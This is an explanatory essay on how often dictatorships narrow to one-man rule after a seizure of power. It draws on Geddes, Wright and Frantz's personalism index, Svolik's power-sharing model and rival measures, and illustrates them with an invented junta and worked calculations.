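# How often ruling groups narrow to one ruler after seizing power

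## What counts as a seizure of power and as narrowing to one ruler

Dictatorships rarely begin as the work of one person. A group of officers plans a coup, a party wins a civil war, or an elected government shuts its rivals out of the next election, and one member of the group takes the top post. Some of these leaders still answer to colleagues who can overrule or remove them. Others gain control of appointments, the security forces and the ruling party, until their former partners hold office only as long as the leader wants them there. Political scientists call this increase in one person's control "personalization". There have been enough dictatorships since 1946 to count how often it follows a seizure of power, but the share depends heavily on which takeovers qualify, what counts as narrowing, and whether it is a share of governments, rulers or years.

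Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) argues that every dictatorship has to settle one conflict between the rulers and the population and another between the dictator and the elites who govern with him. Svolik calls the second the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Narrowing to one ruler is a possible result of this second conflict, and it can happen without ordinary citizens noticing much.

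### The terms, applied to an invented junta

Suppose that five officers, General Adan and Colonels Brem, Casto, Dorr and Elek, send troops to the presidential palace and oust an elected president. The five are the core of a *seizure group*. The term comes from *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), where it means the people who oust the incumbent and begin a dictatorship, together with their organised supporters. So the group also includes the part of the army that supports the five, even if most of those soldiers knew nothing of the plot.

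Some months later Adan finds that he cannot govern without the chief of police and the head of a large regional party, so he gives each of them a ministry. Elek has left for an embassy abroad, where nobody consults him. The *ruling coalition* consists of the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power and who share decisions or spoils with him. It now includes the police chief and the party head, but no longer Elek. The coup fixed the membership of the seizure group, whereas the ruling coalition can change every month. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) use a similar concept, the leadership group, which consists of the few people who actually make the most important decisions and whose support the leader has to keep.

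Adan is the *dictator* because he chairs the council, regardless of how much power he has; he may have one vote in five. He is also the *first leader*, meaning the first dictator of a *regime*. A regime is a continuous period in which the same group governs under the same basic rules, and it can outlast any leader. If Brem replaces Adan and the same circle of officers still chooses who governs, the regime continues under a new leader.

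A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, used as a starting estimate for a new case. That share depends on what is counted as a case. Suppose Adan chairs the junta's council for two years as an equal of the other members. Brem then takes over with the others' consent, shares power for two years, and rules unchecked for six more, until rebels from another region capture the capital. Power narrowed to one ruler in one regime out of one, under one leader out of two, and under none of the one first leader, and one man ruled unchecked in six years out of ten. All four figures are correct. The count by regimes helps estimate whether a new group will ever end up under one man, while the count by first leaders helps estimate whether the present chairman will be that man.

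### A smaller circle, more personal control, and unchecked rule

"Narrowing" can mean at least three things, and writers on dictatorship slide between them easily.

Narrowing can mean that fewer people sit in the inner circle. If Dorr and Elek retire and nobody takes their seats, three officers decide what five used to decide. This doesn't make Adan stronger. Each remaining colonel now has a larger share of the vote, and two of them together can still outvote him. Turkey after the 1980 coup is a real case of a very small circle without one-man rule, at least as Geddes and colleagues describe it. The high command planned the takeover, the generals voted on it, and the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie then ruled with General Kenan Evren in a consultative council. The same officers later supervised an orderly return to civilian government.

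Narrowing can also mean that one person gains more control, whatever the size of the ruling circle. All five officers may keep their seats while Adan takes personal command of the intelligence service and begins to decide alone who gets which ministry. The circle can even grow if he adds people who owe him their careers. In Zambia, Kenneth Kaunda's party won a fair election in 1964 and then used intimidation and violence to keep its rivals out. Kaunda picked the members of the party's executive committee himself until 1967. When later internal elections split the committee along ethnic and regional lines, he took control of it again. Counting the committee's members would not have revealed these shifts in control. Geddes and colleagues think they mattered because people whom a dictator selects cannot limit what he does.

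Finally, "narrowing" can mean unchecked one-man rule, where nobody left in the circle can block the leader's decisions or credibly threaten to remove him, while he can remove any of them. A leader can gain a great deal of personal control without reaching this point. Controlling the intelligence service makes Adan more powerful than he was as chairman alone, but three colonels with tank regiments may still be able to force him into exile. An analyst who counts any rise in control will therefore find far more narrowing than one who counts only unchecked rule.

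One-man rule is also different from narrowing, which is a change in how concentrated power is. Geddes and colleagues observe that few new dictators can, on the first day, decide who joins the inner circle or give orders to the secret police, so it makes sense to speak of power *becoming* concentrated. But if Adan had owned a private army before the coup and dictated terms to the colonels from the first day, the country would have had one-man rule without narrowing. Below, *personalism* means the degree to which the dictator personally controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party, and *personalization* means a rise in personalism. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure personalism with a yearly index built from eight observed behaviours.

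### What the two main data projects record

Most of the cross-national evidence comes from two projects that cover nearly the same decades and count different things.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz use the regime as their basic unit. In their article on the data, they identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in independent countries that had more than one million inhabitants in 2009. The data has one row for each country in each year of dictatorship, which makes 4,587 country-years. Coders looked up facts, such as how a regime fell or how many people died in the transition. The three political scientists decided which facts to ask for and how to interpret them. This makes the work easier to replicate than a classification by general impression, though those decisions still involve a good deal of judgement.

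A regime starts, under their rules, in one of three ways:

- Someone takes power by means other than a reasonably fair and competitive election or a constitutional succession to an elected leader.
- An elected government changes the formal or informal rules so as to limit competition in later elections.
- The military permits competitive elections but bars a party that many citizens would vote for, or dictates policy in important areas.

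A regime ends when the incumbents lose a competitive election and let the winner take office, when force replaces them with a different ruling group, or when the rulers themselves markedly change the rules about who can lead or set major policy. Geddes and colleagues require the incumbents to lose the election because outsiders often cannot tell whether an election that the incumbents won was fair. They therefore date the end of Jerry Rawlings's regime in Ghana to the election of 2000, while many other analysts date it to the first multiparty election in 1992. The later date adds eight years to the regime's length but does not change the number of regimes counted.

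Cases in which one officer ousts another are hard to classify. If Brem removes Adan and governs with the same council, that is a change of leader. If Brem's supporters come from a different region or ethnic group and Adan's people lose their influence, it is a change of regime, and Brem becomes a first leader. Occasionally a peaceful succession is also counted as a change of regime. Paul Biya was prime minister of Cameroon when he succeeded President Ahmadou Ahidjo, whose coalition had spanned several regions and ethnic groups. Biya soon began to concentrate power in his own small southern group, so Geddes and colleagues start a new regime in 1983. He counts as a first leader because he narrowed the coalition he inherited. Including such leaders would raise a rate calculated on first leaders, since narrowing is also the outcome being measured. The distortion is probably small, because only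 a handful of successions fall under this rule.

Svolik's project covers institutions, leaders and ruling coalitions in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. Its leader file builds on Archigos, an older dataset of political leaders. Each entry covers one leader's time in office, from the day he enters to the day he leaves, or to the end of 2008 if he was still in office. Documentation published as *svolik_leader* lists 708 entries from 135 countries, including a few states too small to meet the population minimum used by Geddes and colleagues. For each entry, the file records how the leader entered and left office (by coup, election, revolt, natural death and so on) and whether he had belonged to the governing camp beforehand.

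In 420 of the 708 entries, the leader came from inside the government he went on to head. Some of the others were caretakers, and 59 entries end with a leader stepping down after an explicitly temporary term. A rate calculated over all 708 entries therefore describes dictators in general, not just the founders of new dictatorships. The file is excellent evidence on how long rulers lasted and who removed them, but it has no column that rates a leader's power over his colleagues, so it is only indirect evidence on whether power had narrowed.

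The meaning of "coup" also differs between the projects. Geddes, Wright and Frantz use it only for an overthrow by members of the regime's own military, and they point out that Svolik uses it for any replacement of the dictator by regime insiders. If the head of the regional party forced Adan out with the help of the police, it would be a coup only under Svolik's definition.

A leader's tenure, a regime and an unbroken period of dictatorship are easy to confuse because in some countries they coincide. Iran, however, had one continuous period of autocracy between 1925 and 2010, but two regimes (the Pahlavi monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979) and four rulers, two in each regime. Geddes and colleagues calculate that, across all dictatorships, leaders last about seven years on average before being ousted, half as long as the average regime, and that the regime survives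 the fall of its dictator about half the time. A study that follows leaders will therefore count many more endings than one that follows regimes.

The data from both projects end well before the present. Longer records of leaders exist. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents one that goes back to 1789, but a list of rulers does not by itself show how much power each held.

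### How dictatorships begin, and which attempts drop out

Some of the 280 regimes began without anything like the invented junta. Geddes and colleagues sort the beginnings into six kinds. The table gives each kind's share of the regimes and an example from the book.

| How the dictatorship began | Share of all | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 45% | Chile, 1973 |
| Foreign imposition, including some handovers by colonial powers | 16% | Party governments that Soviet forces installed in Eastern Europe |
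| Elected government turning authoritarian | 15% | Venezuela under Hugo Chávez |
| Insurgency | 14% | The Sandinistas in Nicaragua, 1979 |
| Popular uprising | 5% | Haiti, 1986 |
| Rule change by an autocratic elite | 5% | Guatemala, 1985 |

In about a fifth of these cases, the group that took control was already in government. An elected party that bans its opponents, or a group of generals who let civilians share power on restricted terms, is protecting power it already holds. In foreign impositions, an occupier or a departing colonial power often chose the first leader and wrote the rules. Excluding these three kinds leaves the cases in which an incumbent government fell to its own soldiers, to rebels or to crowds. These make up 64 percent of the total, and seven in ten of them are coups, so a base rate for "groups that seize power" is largely a base rate for army officers.

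The make-up of the groups supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Soldiers led 50 percent of the seizures and parties led 40 percent, with 8 percent counted as both and 18 percent as neither. Only 30 percent of the new regimes replaced a democracy, while 42 percent replaced another dictatorship and 26 percent followed foreign rule. One new dictatorship in five began with armed men overthrowing an elected government, which is probably what most people picture.

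The ways dictatorships begin have also changed. Few colonies remain, and coups have become rarer since the Cold War ended, although they still started more than a third of new dictatorships between 1990 and 2010. Popular uprisings started a larger share in those two decades than before. A rate averaged over the whole period therefore gives more weight to coups and colonial handovers than a forecaster today might want.

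Geddes and colleagues leave out provisional governments that take charge of a transition, hold the promised elections and let the winners take office. If the provisional rulers make themselves permanent instead, they count as a dictatorship. In Haiti, a council of officers and civilians took over from the Duvalier family in 1986 to hold elections, but its officers prevented democratization, so the case is included. Because the rule depends on what a group eventually does, nobody can know on the first day whether a group that promises elections will end up among the 280 regimes in the data. A rate drawn from these regimes applies to groups that went on to rule as dictators. It is probably too high for a group that has just seized power, since groups that hand over power promptly have little time to narrow to one ruler.

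The present data grew out of Geddes's 1999 classification, which was even stricter about what to leave out. It excluded every period of autocracy that lasted less than three years, which would remove the very juntas that fell apart before anyone could dominate them.

Failed attempts are also missing, and they are the majority. Geddes and colleagues cite estimates that a little over half of coup attempts succeed and that insurgents win outright about a third of the time, and many plots never reach an attempt. Failure also changes what the surviving groups look like. Before the seizure, a leader has no police to enforce obedience, and followers who feel ignored can leave or inform on the rest, so a plotter who bullies his partners may soon have too few of them to act. The groups that succeed tend to be secretive towards outsiders and fairly collegial among themselves. If a junta is orderly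 and consultative in its first week, that is weak evidence that it will stay that way, because the conspirators needed one another's consent to seize power, and the leader may need much less of it once they control the police and the treasury.

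## How the concentration of power in one person is measured

Outsiders seldom see how much consent a dictator still needs from his colleagues, because the inner circle usually settles policy in private. A vote in cabinet or parliament may only ratify what a few people have already agreed. Researchers therefore infer a ruler's power from things they can observe, such as who appoints the generals. They used to give each regime a single label. Newer measures give each regime a score for every year, so analysts can examine when power narrowed and by how much, but the answer often depends on which measure they use.

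### One label for the life of a regime

Barbara Geddes's 1999 classification sorted dictatorships by who controlled policy and the choice of leader: a group of officers in a military regime, the ruling party's organisation in a party regime, and the leader himself in a personalist regime. The 2014 version, by Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, adds monarchies and has hybrid types for regimes that fit more than one description, such as Suharto's Indonesia, which had features of military, party and personal rule.

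Each regime keeps the same label from its first year to its last. If the invented junta ended with six years of unchecked rule by Colonel Brem, coders looking back would probably call the whole regime personalist, or a military-personalist hybrid, including the four earlier years in which nobody dominated. Svolik objects that such labels cannot be used to date a change. This is a serious problem for estimating a base rate, because a count of personalist regimes will include some in which one man dominated from the first day and power never narrowed.

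The older scheme classifies North Korea as a hybrid of party and personal rule throughout, so it misses how Kim Il-sung's power changed over time. In the yearly scores that Geddes and colleagues later produced, the regime is only moderately personalist in its first years, under Soviet tutelage, but Kim's control over the rest of the party elite increases dramatically in the late 1950s and even more during the 1960s.

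A country can have both a strong ruling party and a leader who controls it, but the labels also treat party rule and personal rule as alternatives. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, analysed dozens of recorded features of dictatorships and found three dimensions that vary over time, namely party dominance, military rule and personalism. None of the three corresponds to the usual scales from democracy to autocracy, so personalism is distinct from how autocratic a country is. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, give the examples of the Soviet Union after Stalin, a full autocracy with relatively strong institutions, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, which mixed democratic and autocratic elements but had highly concentrated rule.

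### The eight yearly indicators

Coders record the eight behaviours behind the personalism index for every dictatorship, including those with weak leaders.

| Indicator | What coders look for |
|---|---|
| Control of the security apparatus | The dictator picks the head of the security service in apparent disregard of the military hierarchy, creates a new agency, or puts a relative or close friend in charge of one |
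| Loyal paramilitary | He creates an armed force outside the army's chain of command, gives its command to a relative or friend, or recruits it mainly from his own tribe, clan or region |
| Control of the party executive | He chooses or vetoes members of the ruling party's executive committee |
| Rubber-stamp executive | The committee approves his decisions, with no sign of real debate over policy |
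| Control of appointments | He decides who gets important posts in the government, the military and the party |
| New support party | He or a close ally founds a new ruling party |
| Control of promotions | He promotes officers who are loyal to him or who share his ethnic, tribal, partisan or religious group |
| Purges of officers | He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

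Each item is meant to measure power that the dictator gains at his colleagues' expense. A dictator who controls the security police knows things his colleagues don't, and he can order officers to arrest them. A private armed force makes it harder for the regular army to threaten him. Coders leave out party militias and forces that a government raises to fight insurgents, since these don't necessarily strengthen the dictator against his colleagues.

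Both items on the party committee concern whether the leader depends on its members or they depend on the leader. In communist Hungary, Mátyás Rákosi began with a politburo (the party's top committee) split about equally between allies who had spent the war with him in Moscow and communists who had spent it underground or in jail at home. He hadn't chosen the leaders of the home group. Over the following years he used treason charges and show trials to eliminate those with their own following, and by the early 1950s he decided who joined the politburo and who left. Hungary was a party regime before and after, so its label would not have changed, but the yearly indicators can register Rákosi's growing control over the politburo.

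Founding a new party strengthens a leader more indirectly, by bringing his own recruits into the ruling group and diluting the influence of those who helped seize power. Once a dictator or his ally has founded a support party, coders mark the indicator as present for every later year of his rule, even if he loses control of the party. The index is therefore probably a little better at registering gains in his power than losses.

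### From eight answers to one score

The simplest score would be the number of indicators present, from zero to eight. That would treat founding a party as exactly as informative as controlling the secret police. Geddes and colleagues instead use a two-parameter item response model, a technique best known from exam scoring, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. For each indicator, the model gives the probability that a ruler shows the behaviour:

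Pr(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here y is 1 if the ruler shows the behaviour in a given year and 0 if he doesn't. Theta (θ) is his level of personalism that year, which nobody can observe directly. Each indicator has its own a and b, which the model estimates from the data.

The *difficulty*, b, is the level of θ at which a ruler is as likely as not to show the behaviour. At that level, θ − b is zero and the formula gives one half. Behaviour that only very dominant rulers show has a high b.

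The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the probability changes around that level. A one-unit rise in θ multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(a), which is about 2.7 when a is 1 and about 7.4 when a is 2. If a were close to zero, weak and dominant rulers would show the behaviour about equally often, so an analyst would learn almost nothing about a ruler's power from seeing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the indicators have a = 2 and b = 0: control of the security apparatus, control of the party executive, control of appointments, control of promotions, and a rubber-stamp committee. The other three, a loyal paramilitary, a new party and purges, have a = 1 and b = 1. A ruler at θ = 1 then has an 88 percent chance of showing each of the first five and a 50 percent chance of showing each of the other three.

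Scoring a ruler means working backwards from his behaviour to the θ that fits it best. The calculation needs one more assumption, because the formula alone would put a ruler with none of the eight behaviours at minus infinity. A common choice is that θ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one. The best-fitting θ then solves

Σ a·y = θ + Σ a·Pr(y = 1)

where both sums run over the eight indicators. In his first year Adan controls appointments and nothing else, so the left side is 2, and the right side equals 2 when θ is about −0.65. The next year he gains two more indicators. The table shows two ways in which this could happen, with the extreme cases for comparison. The last column sets the lowest possible θ to 0 and the highest to 1, which is the simplest way to rescale.

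| Indicators that Adan shows | Σ a·y | θ | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.18 | 0 |
| Appointments only | 2 | −0.65 | 0.20 |
| Appointments, loyal paramilitary, purges | 4 | −0.28 | 0.33 |
| Appointments, security apparatus, promotions | 6 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| All eight | 13 | 1.54 | 1 |

Adan gains two indicators either way, but control of the security apparatus and promotions raises his score almost twice as much as a paramilitary and purges do. The difference comes entirely from a, the weight of each indicator. The model ranks rulers with the same eight items on record only by the sum of a over the behaviours they show. Rare behaviour gets no extra weight for being rare, so a shocking purge could move the score less than a quiet change in who signs promotion orders.

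How the indicators are weighted makes little difference to the index. Geddes and colleagues also combined them by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their joint variation as possible, and the result correlates with the index at 0.99. Anyone who distrusts item response models can therefore use this simpler method and get nearly the same ranking. They also added four indicators, including whether the dictator gives relatives high office and whether he leads the ruling party, and this longer version correlates with the original at 0.98. These checks don't test whether the coders recorded the behaviours correctly, since every version uses their answers.

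### Gains and losses in China and Vietnam

On average, leaderships in the data start out fairly collegial and power then becomes more concentrated, but individual countries also show large falls in concentration. In China, the leadership that took power in 1949 was highly collegial. Mao Zedong concentrated a modest amount of power during the 1950s and lost ground after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced industrialisation. His score rose rapidly in the 1960s, during the Cultural Revolution, and fell again in the 1970s as his health failed. Later Chinese leaderships were unusually collegial, apart from a short period under Deng Xiaoping. The scores end in 2010, so they leave out Xi Jinping, who, according to Blattman and colleagues, has systematically removed institutional checks.

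In Vietnam, the first dictator, Ho Chi Minh, never concentrated much power in his own hands. The score rises a little in the late 1960s, when Le Duan was establishing himself as Ho's successor and the faction that opposed escalating the war in the south lost its place. It rises much further between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Le Duan put his son in charge of the secret police and gave other relatives important posts, and a purge of pro-Chinese factions gave him control over military promotions. The score drops in 1986, the year he died.

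A dictator who has gained a lot of control can lose some of it to the same colleagues while staying in office, as Mao did after the Great Leap Forward. An analyst who asks whether a regime ever reached a high score for concentration of power would classify China differently from one who asks whether it had a high score in its last recorded year, though both would have read the data correctly.

Coders describe the situation on January 1, so if a dictator takes over the security police in March, the change first appears in the index the following year. This lag matters a good deal when measuring how quickly power narrowed in a junta that lasted eighteen months, though it hardly matters for a long rule like Mao's.

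### Rival measures of a ruler's power

Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner published another yearly measure in 2020. Blattman and colleagues describe it as mainly reflecting control over political office and freedom from military and party constraints. Its evidence includes how many positions the ruler holds, whether his immediate family hold office, and whether he has a party and where it came from. It also comes from an item response model, but it gives less weight to control over the security forces. It smooths scores across a leader's years in office, which reduces noise but probably blurs sudden changes, and that is a disadvantage for studying how quickly a leader overpowers his partners.

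A more basic disagreement concerns what the other members of the elite need in order to restrain a ruler. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that holding important posts is not enough. They must also be able to act together, which is harder when they represent many different interests. His measure covers 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 and combines two scores:

elite collective action = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

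Power-sharing depends on things like whether the army is powerful, whether the ruling party predates the dictator, and whether he tolerates a legislature with real disputes. Cohesion falls if, for example, he has divided the military command or if the army and a party both hold influence. The measure multiplies power-sharing by cohesion, so a cohesive elite with little power still scores low. North Korea's elite is quite cohesive because nearly everyone belongs to one party, but the leader shares so little power that the overall score is low. Power-sharing and cohesion are only weakly correlated across the data (0.23).

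Three measures of how power is concentrated disagree about Mexico. Under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, presidents shared power with the party and left when their terms ended. Political reforms in 1977 and 1983 let in genuine opposition parties and gave more power to local authorities. Kaire argues that the ruling coalition became a mixture of people with conflicting interests, and that later presidents grew stronger and could sideline union and oil-industry leaders who had once been indispensable. His measure of elite influence declines from 1977 onwards. The index by Geddes and colleagues varies too little in Mexico to register a shift. Gandhi and Sumner's measure puts elite influence at a record high under Presidents de la Madrid and Salinas, whom Kaire considers dominant.

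In Zimbabwe, Gandhi and Sumner's scores indicate that the army and party officials under Robert Mugabe were weak, while the other two measures indicate that they had more influence. Members of his own regime eventually removed Mugabe. This fits the higher estimates but is weak evidence of how strong these officials were in the 1980s, because it happened almost four decades after he took power.

Kaire also objects that the standard two-parameter model gives each indicator the same a and b in every regime, as if a legislature meant the same under a dominant party as under a junta. His own model lets both numbers vary between regimes. In simulated data where they did vary, the standard model's estimates of θ had 20 percent more error. The simulation doesn't show how much a and b actually vary for the eight behaviours in the personalism index. I would guess that control of the secret police varies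 less in meaning than the existence of a legislature does.

Kaire also compared how well the three measures predict a government's human rights record. All three predict it in the full data, and his predicts it best. This is evidence that his measure contains real information, but it doesn't settle which measure best captures a ruler's power over his colleagues. A dictator who tolerates a lively legislature may be less repressive for reasons that have little to do with whether his inner circle can restrain him.

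The broadest comparison comes from Blattman and colleagues, who study economic growth under six measures of personalism. Besides Gandhi and Sumner's measure, the older regime labels and the yearly index, they use three that also cover democracies:

- a rating of constraints on the executive from Polity, a long-running dataset on political institutions;
- an index of presidentialism from V-Dem, a project that surveys country experts;
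- a count of the branches of government that can veto a change of policy.

Within autocracies, these measures correlate with one another at between 0.12 and 0.46, mostly around 0.2. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate at between 0.73 and 0.92. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because three-quarters of the autocratic observations score zero on the veto count, which therefore cannot distinguish a politburo dominated by its leader from one whose members argue. The correlation of only about 0.13 between the yearly index and Gandhi and Sumner's measure is more troubling, because both are meant to measure how concentrated power is within a dictatorship. At that level, each accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other.

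The six measures broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist, though not on the exact years. They classify Mao's rule inconsistently. The older labels and the yearly index differ on Iran under both the Shah and the clerics, even though the same three political scientists produced them. A finding about personalism under one measure may therefore not hold under another. Blattman and colleagues, for example, find significantly slower growth in personalist autocracies than in institutionalised ones when they use Gandhi and Sumner's measure or the veto count, but no significant difference when they use the yearly index.

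The yearly index still looks like the best measure of whether a leader gains control over the people he took power with. It covers the security forces, which a leader can use directly against his partners, and its score can change from year to year. The low correlations are a good reason to check any rate calculated from it against a second measure.

### Hindsight, missing information and the lack of a threshold

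Coders rely heavily on histories and country studies, whose writers often knew what eventually happened to the ruler. A historian who knows that a ruler became all-powerful may describe his early appointments as steps in a plan. If the ruler's colleagues had removed him in the third year, the same appointments might look like routine staffing. This hindsight would make early scores too high for rulers who later dominated and too low for those who fell, and so exaggerate how well early control predicts a long rule. Geddes and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about specific acts, such as whether a relative commands the security police, instead of how powerful the leader was. This helps most with indicators that leave public evidence, but coders must still use judgement to decide whether a dictator really controls appointments.

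For the rubber-stamp indicator, coders treat reports of disagreement in the party committee as a sign that the dictator has not monopolised policy, and the absence of such reports as a sign that he has. They would therefore code a committee that argues in secret the same way as one that obeys.

A single fact can also count toward several indicators. Geddes and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein's appointment of relatives to the high command, the security apparatus and the Republican Guard is evidence for three of them. The item response model assumes that the eight answers are independent once θ is fixed. If three answers come from the same passage in one book, a mistake in that passage affects all three, and the model understates the score's uncertainty.

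To validate the scores, Geddes and colleagues compare them with the histories of six dictatorships, including China, Vietnam and Paraguay. The scores follow the known events well. In Paraguay, for instance, the personalism score falls steeply in the 1980s as Alfredo Stroessner ages and his inner circle begins to fight over the succession, then recovers briefly before a member of that circle ousts him. This match supports the method of combining the indicators, but it is a weaker check on the coding, because the histories used to judge the scores resemble those the coders had read.

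Even if coded perfectly, the eight indicators would not measure the size of the ruling coalition. All eight can stay the same when members of the inner circle leave and nobody replaces them, so a score of 0.8 does not show how many people share power.

The scale has no natural units, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the ruler holds 80 percent of the power, or twice as much as a ruler at 0.4. In the invented example, gaining control of the security apparatus and promotions raises Adan's score by 0.25 when he previously controlled only appointments. The same gains would add 0.38 if he already showed the other six behaviours. A score of 1 is the top of the scale, but others in the country may still be able to remove a ruler who has it.

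No point on the scale marks the start of one-man rule, so counting the rulers who reached it requires choosing a cutoff. Blattman and colleagues split the yearly index at its median, which is reasonable for comparing growth in more and less personalist autocracies. But the median can't show whether power has narrowed to one ruler, because about half of all years of dictatorship would qualify however much power the rulers had. A cutoff based on particular behaviours, such as a ruler controlling the security police, promotions and the party executive all at once, would have a meaning outside the sample. Different analysts would choose different behaviours, though, and the share of regimes counted as ending up under one ruler would change with their choice.

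## Why members of a ruling group lose power to their leader

However one-man rule is defined, a ruler who achieves it takes power from colleagues who had good reason to stop him. In the invented junta, the four colonels command tanks and Adan has one vote in five. Three accounts help explain how he could still come to dominate them. In Svolik's account, the colonels cannot be sure what Adan is doing until it is too late. Geddes, Wright and Frantz put more weight on the colonels bargaining with him separately. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin start from the colonels' fear of one another and conclude that a ruling group can stop shrinking well before one man is left.

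### A bargain without an enforcer

Partners in a law firm can sue a partner who takes more than his share of the profits, but members of a junta have no independent court to turn to, because the judges and the police work for the junta. A leader may promise to consult the council before he dismisses a general, but the other members can rely on that promise only to the extent that they can punish him for breaking it, and their last resort is to overthrow him. Boix and Svolik (2009) base their theory of power-sharing in dictatorships on this threat of rebellion.

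Svolik's own model, published in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and developed further in his 2012 book, adds three difficulties. The allies cannot fully observe the leader's attempts to gain power. They face severe consequences if a rebellion fails. And each time the leader gains power unpunished, the next rebellion becomes less likely to succeed, because Adan can use the regiment he gained last year against anyone who rebels this year.

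A simplified version, which treats the four colonels as one actor, shows how these difficulties combine. Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, W what the colonels get if it does, L what they get if it fails, and V what they can expect if they stay loyal. They rebel if

pW + (1 − p)L > V

which is the same as

p > (V − L) / (W − L)

So the colonels need better odds before they act if the punishment for failure is worse (a lower L) or the leader is more generous (a higher V).

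As an invented example, let W be 10 and L be −10. Staying loyal is worth 6 if Adan is content with the power he has, but only 1 if he is in the middle of another grab, since he will be freer to dismiss the colonels afterwards. If the colonels put the probability of a grab at q, then V = 6 − 5q, and they rebel only if q is greater than (0.8 − p) / 0.25. Each completed grab lowers p by six percentage points.

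| Grabs Adan has completed | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How sure the colonels must be that another grab is under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | More than 40% |
| 1 | 64% | More than 64% |
| 2 | 58% | More than 88% |
| 3 | 52% | No evidence is enough |

How sure can they be? Say that they begin each year thinking there is one chance in three that Adan is trying to gain more power. A real grab produces a warning sign, such as the unexplained transfer of a regiment, 60 percent of the time. Innocent reshuffles produce the same sign 15 percent of the time. When the colonels see the sign, Bayes' rule raises their suspicion to

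(1/3 × 0.60) / (1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.15) = 67%

This is enough for a rebellion until Adan has completed two grabs. After that, he can make his third even if the colonels notice the sign. He completes the first two without arousing suspicion 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and he can also get through them by surviving a rebellion.

The colonels also make the opposite mistake, as one in three of their rebellions is against a leader who had kept the bargain. Restraint therefore doesn't make Adan safe. If he leaves the colonels' powers alone in the first year, he still has about a 10 percent chance of losing office to a rebellion set off by a false alarm. If he makes a grab for those powers, his chance of losing office to a rebellion is 42 percent. Whether he tries it depends on how much he values being secure later.

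Svolik calls a leader whose allies can still credibly threaten him a *contested* autocrat, and one who has moved beyond their reach an *established* autocrat. In the example, Adan is contested in the first three rows of the table and established in the last. He may still lose power to a foreign invasion, a popular uprising or a heart attack, but the colonels, acting rationally on what they know, will no longer remove him. Many contested autocrats fall before becoming established. Two leaders who began with the same powers and ambitions can end up very differently because one leader's allies saw a warning sign while they could still remove him.

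Boix and Svolik's theory also explains why a dictator might accept a politburo or a ruling council that limits him. If regular meetings revealed 90 percent of real grabs and cut false alarms to 5 percent, the colonels would be 90 percent sure of a grab when they saw a warning sign. They would then rebel even after two completed grabs, and only one rebellion in ten would be a mistake. Adan's chance of losing office in a year of restraint would fall from about 10 percent to below 4. A leader who doesn't plan to dominate his colleagues therefore gains from letting them watch him. But the council doesn't help the colonels in the last row of the table, who can no longer act on what they learn, even if they are certain of a grab.

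The weakest step in this reasoning is assuming that V stays the same while p falls. If Adan's gains made the colonels much poorer, loyalty would become less attractive as rebellion became harder, and they might threaten him indefinitely. He therefore has to keep paying them well until they can no longer hurt him. This is easier for a leader with oil money than for one with an empty treasury, so the leadership of a poor junta might stay contested for longer, all else being equal.

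Allies who think ahead should also consider the later losses of power that a first loss could lead to, which makes them quicker to rebel. In the model in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023), the ruler gets occasional opportunities to grab power, the opposition gets occasional opportunities to fight him, and mutual suspicion can be self-fulfilling. If the colonels expect a grab whatever they do, they have reason to fight at once, and if Adan expects them to fight whatever he does, he gains nothing from restraint. Two juntas with the same weapons and money could therefore have different histories just because their members expected different things of each other.

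### How a leader plays his partners off against each other

Much of a leader's advantage comes from the fact that the other members of the ruling group are separate people who may not act together. Political scientists had earlier written about "launching groups" that put a dictator in office. Geddes and colleagues use a similar idea, the "seizure group," but don't assume that its members can act together or remove the leader they installed. How well they can do either depends on what the group was like before it took power.

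In their account, members start to lose power when they choose a leader. A group that has just captured a state needs somebody to sign decrees, receive ambassadors and settle disputes. Officers usually pick the highest-ranked among them, because they are used to following the chain of command. The leader then controls revenue and appointments, so the other members depend on him for the things they seized power to get. They can threaten to oust him if he keeps too much for himself, but few of them can carry out the threat alone.

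The leader can therefore bargain with each faction separately. Suppose the junta has 100 million dollars a year to distribute and Adan needs the support of any two of the four colonels to survive. If all four negotiate as a bloc, they can credibly threaten to replace him and might extract 80 million, or 20 million each. If they negotiate separately, he can offer Brem and Casto 15 million each and leave Dorr and Elek with nothing. Dorr would rather have 10 million than nothing, so he offers to take Casto's place at that price, and Casto has to match him. The price keeps falling towards what a colonel could earn outside the government. Adan ends up paying two men a small fraction of what he would have paid four, even though none of the colonels has lost any military strength.

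The excluded colonels, Dorr and Elek, could counter by promising Casto 30 million if he helps them overthrow Adan. But Casto could no more enforce that promise than he could enforce Adan's. The lack of an outside enforcer therefore helps the leader both by letting him break his word and by making his rivals' promises hard to believe. This is also why a faction with a long history of working together is harder to split than a few officers who met to plan a coup.

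Geddes and colleagues add that a leader needs fewer supporters to keep power than the group needed to take it. The plotters had to overcome a government that had its own police, army units and payroll. Once they control these themselves, a smaller number of loyal units can deter most challengers. Within a year or so, the leader no longer needs some of the people who were essential to the coup, and what they receive could go to him and the partners he keeps. Those partners have a reason to accept the exclusions, at least if they are confident they won't be next.

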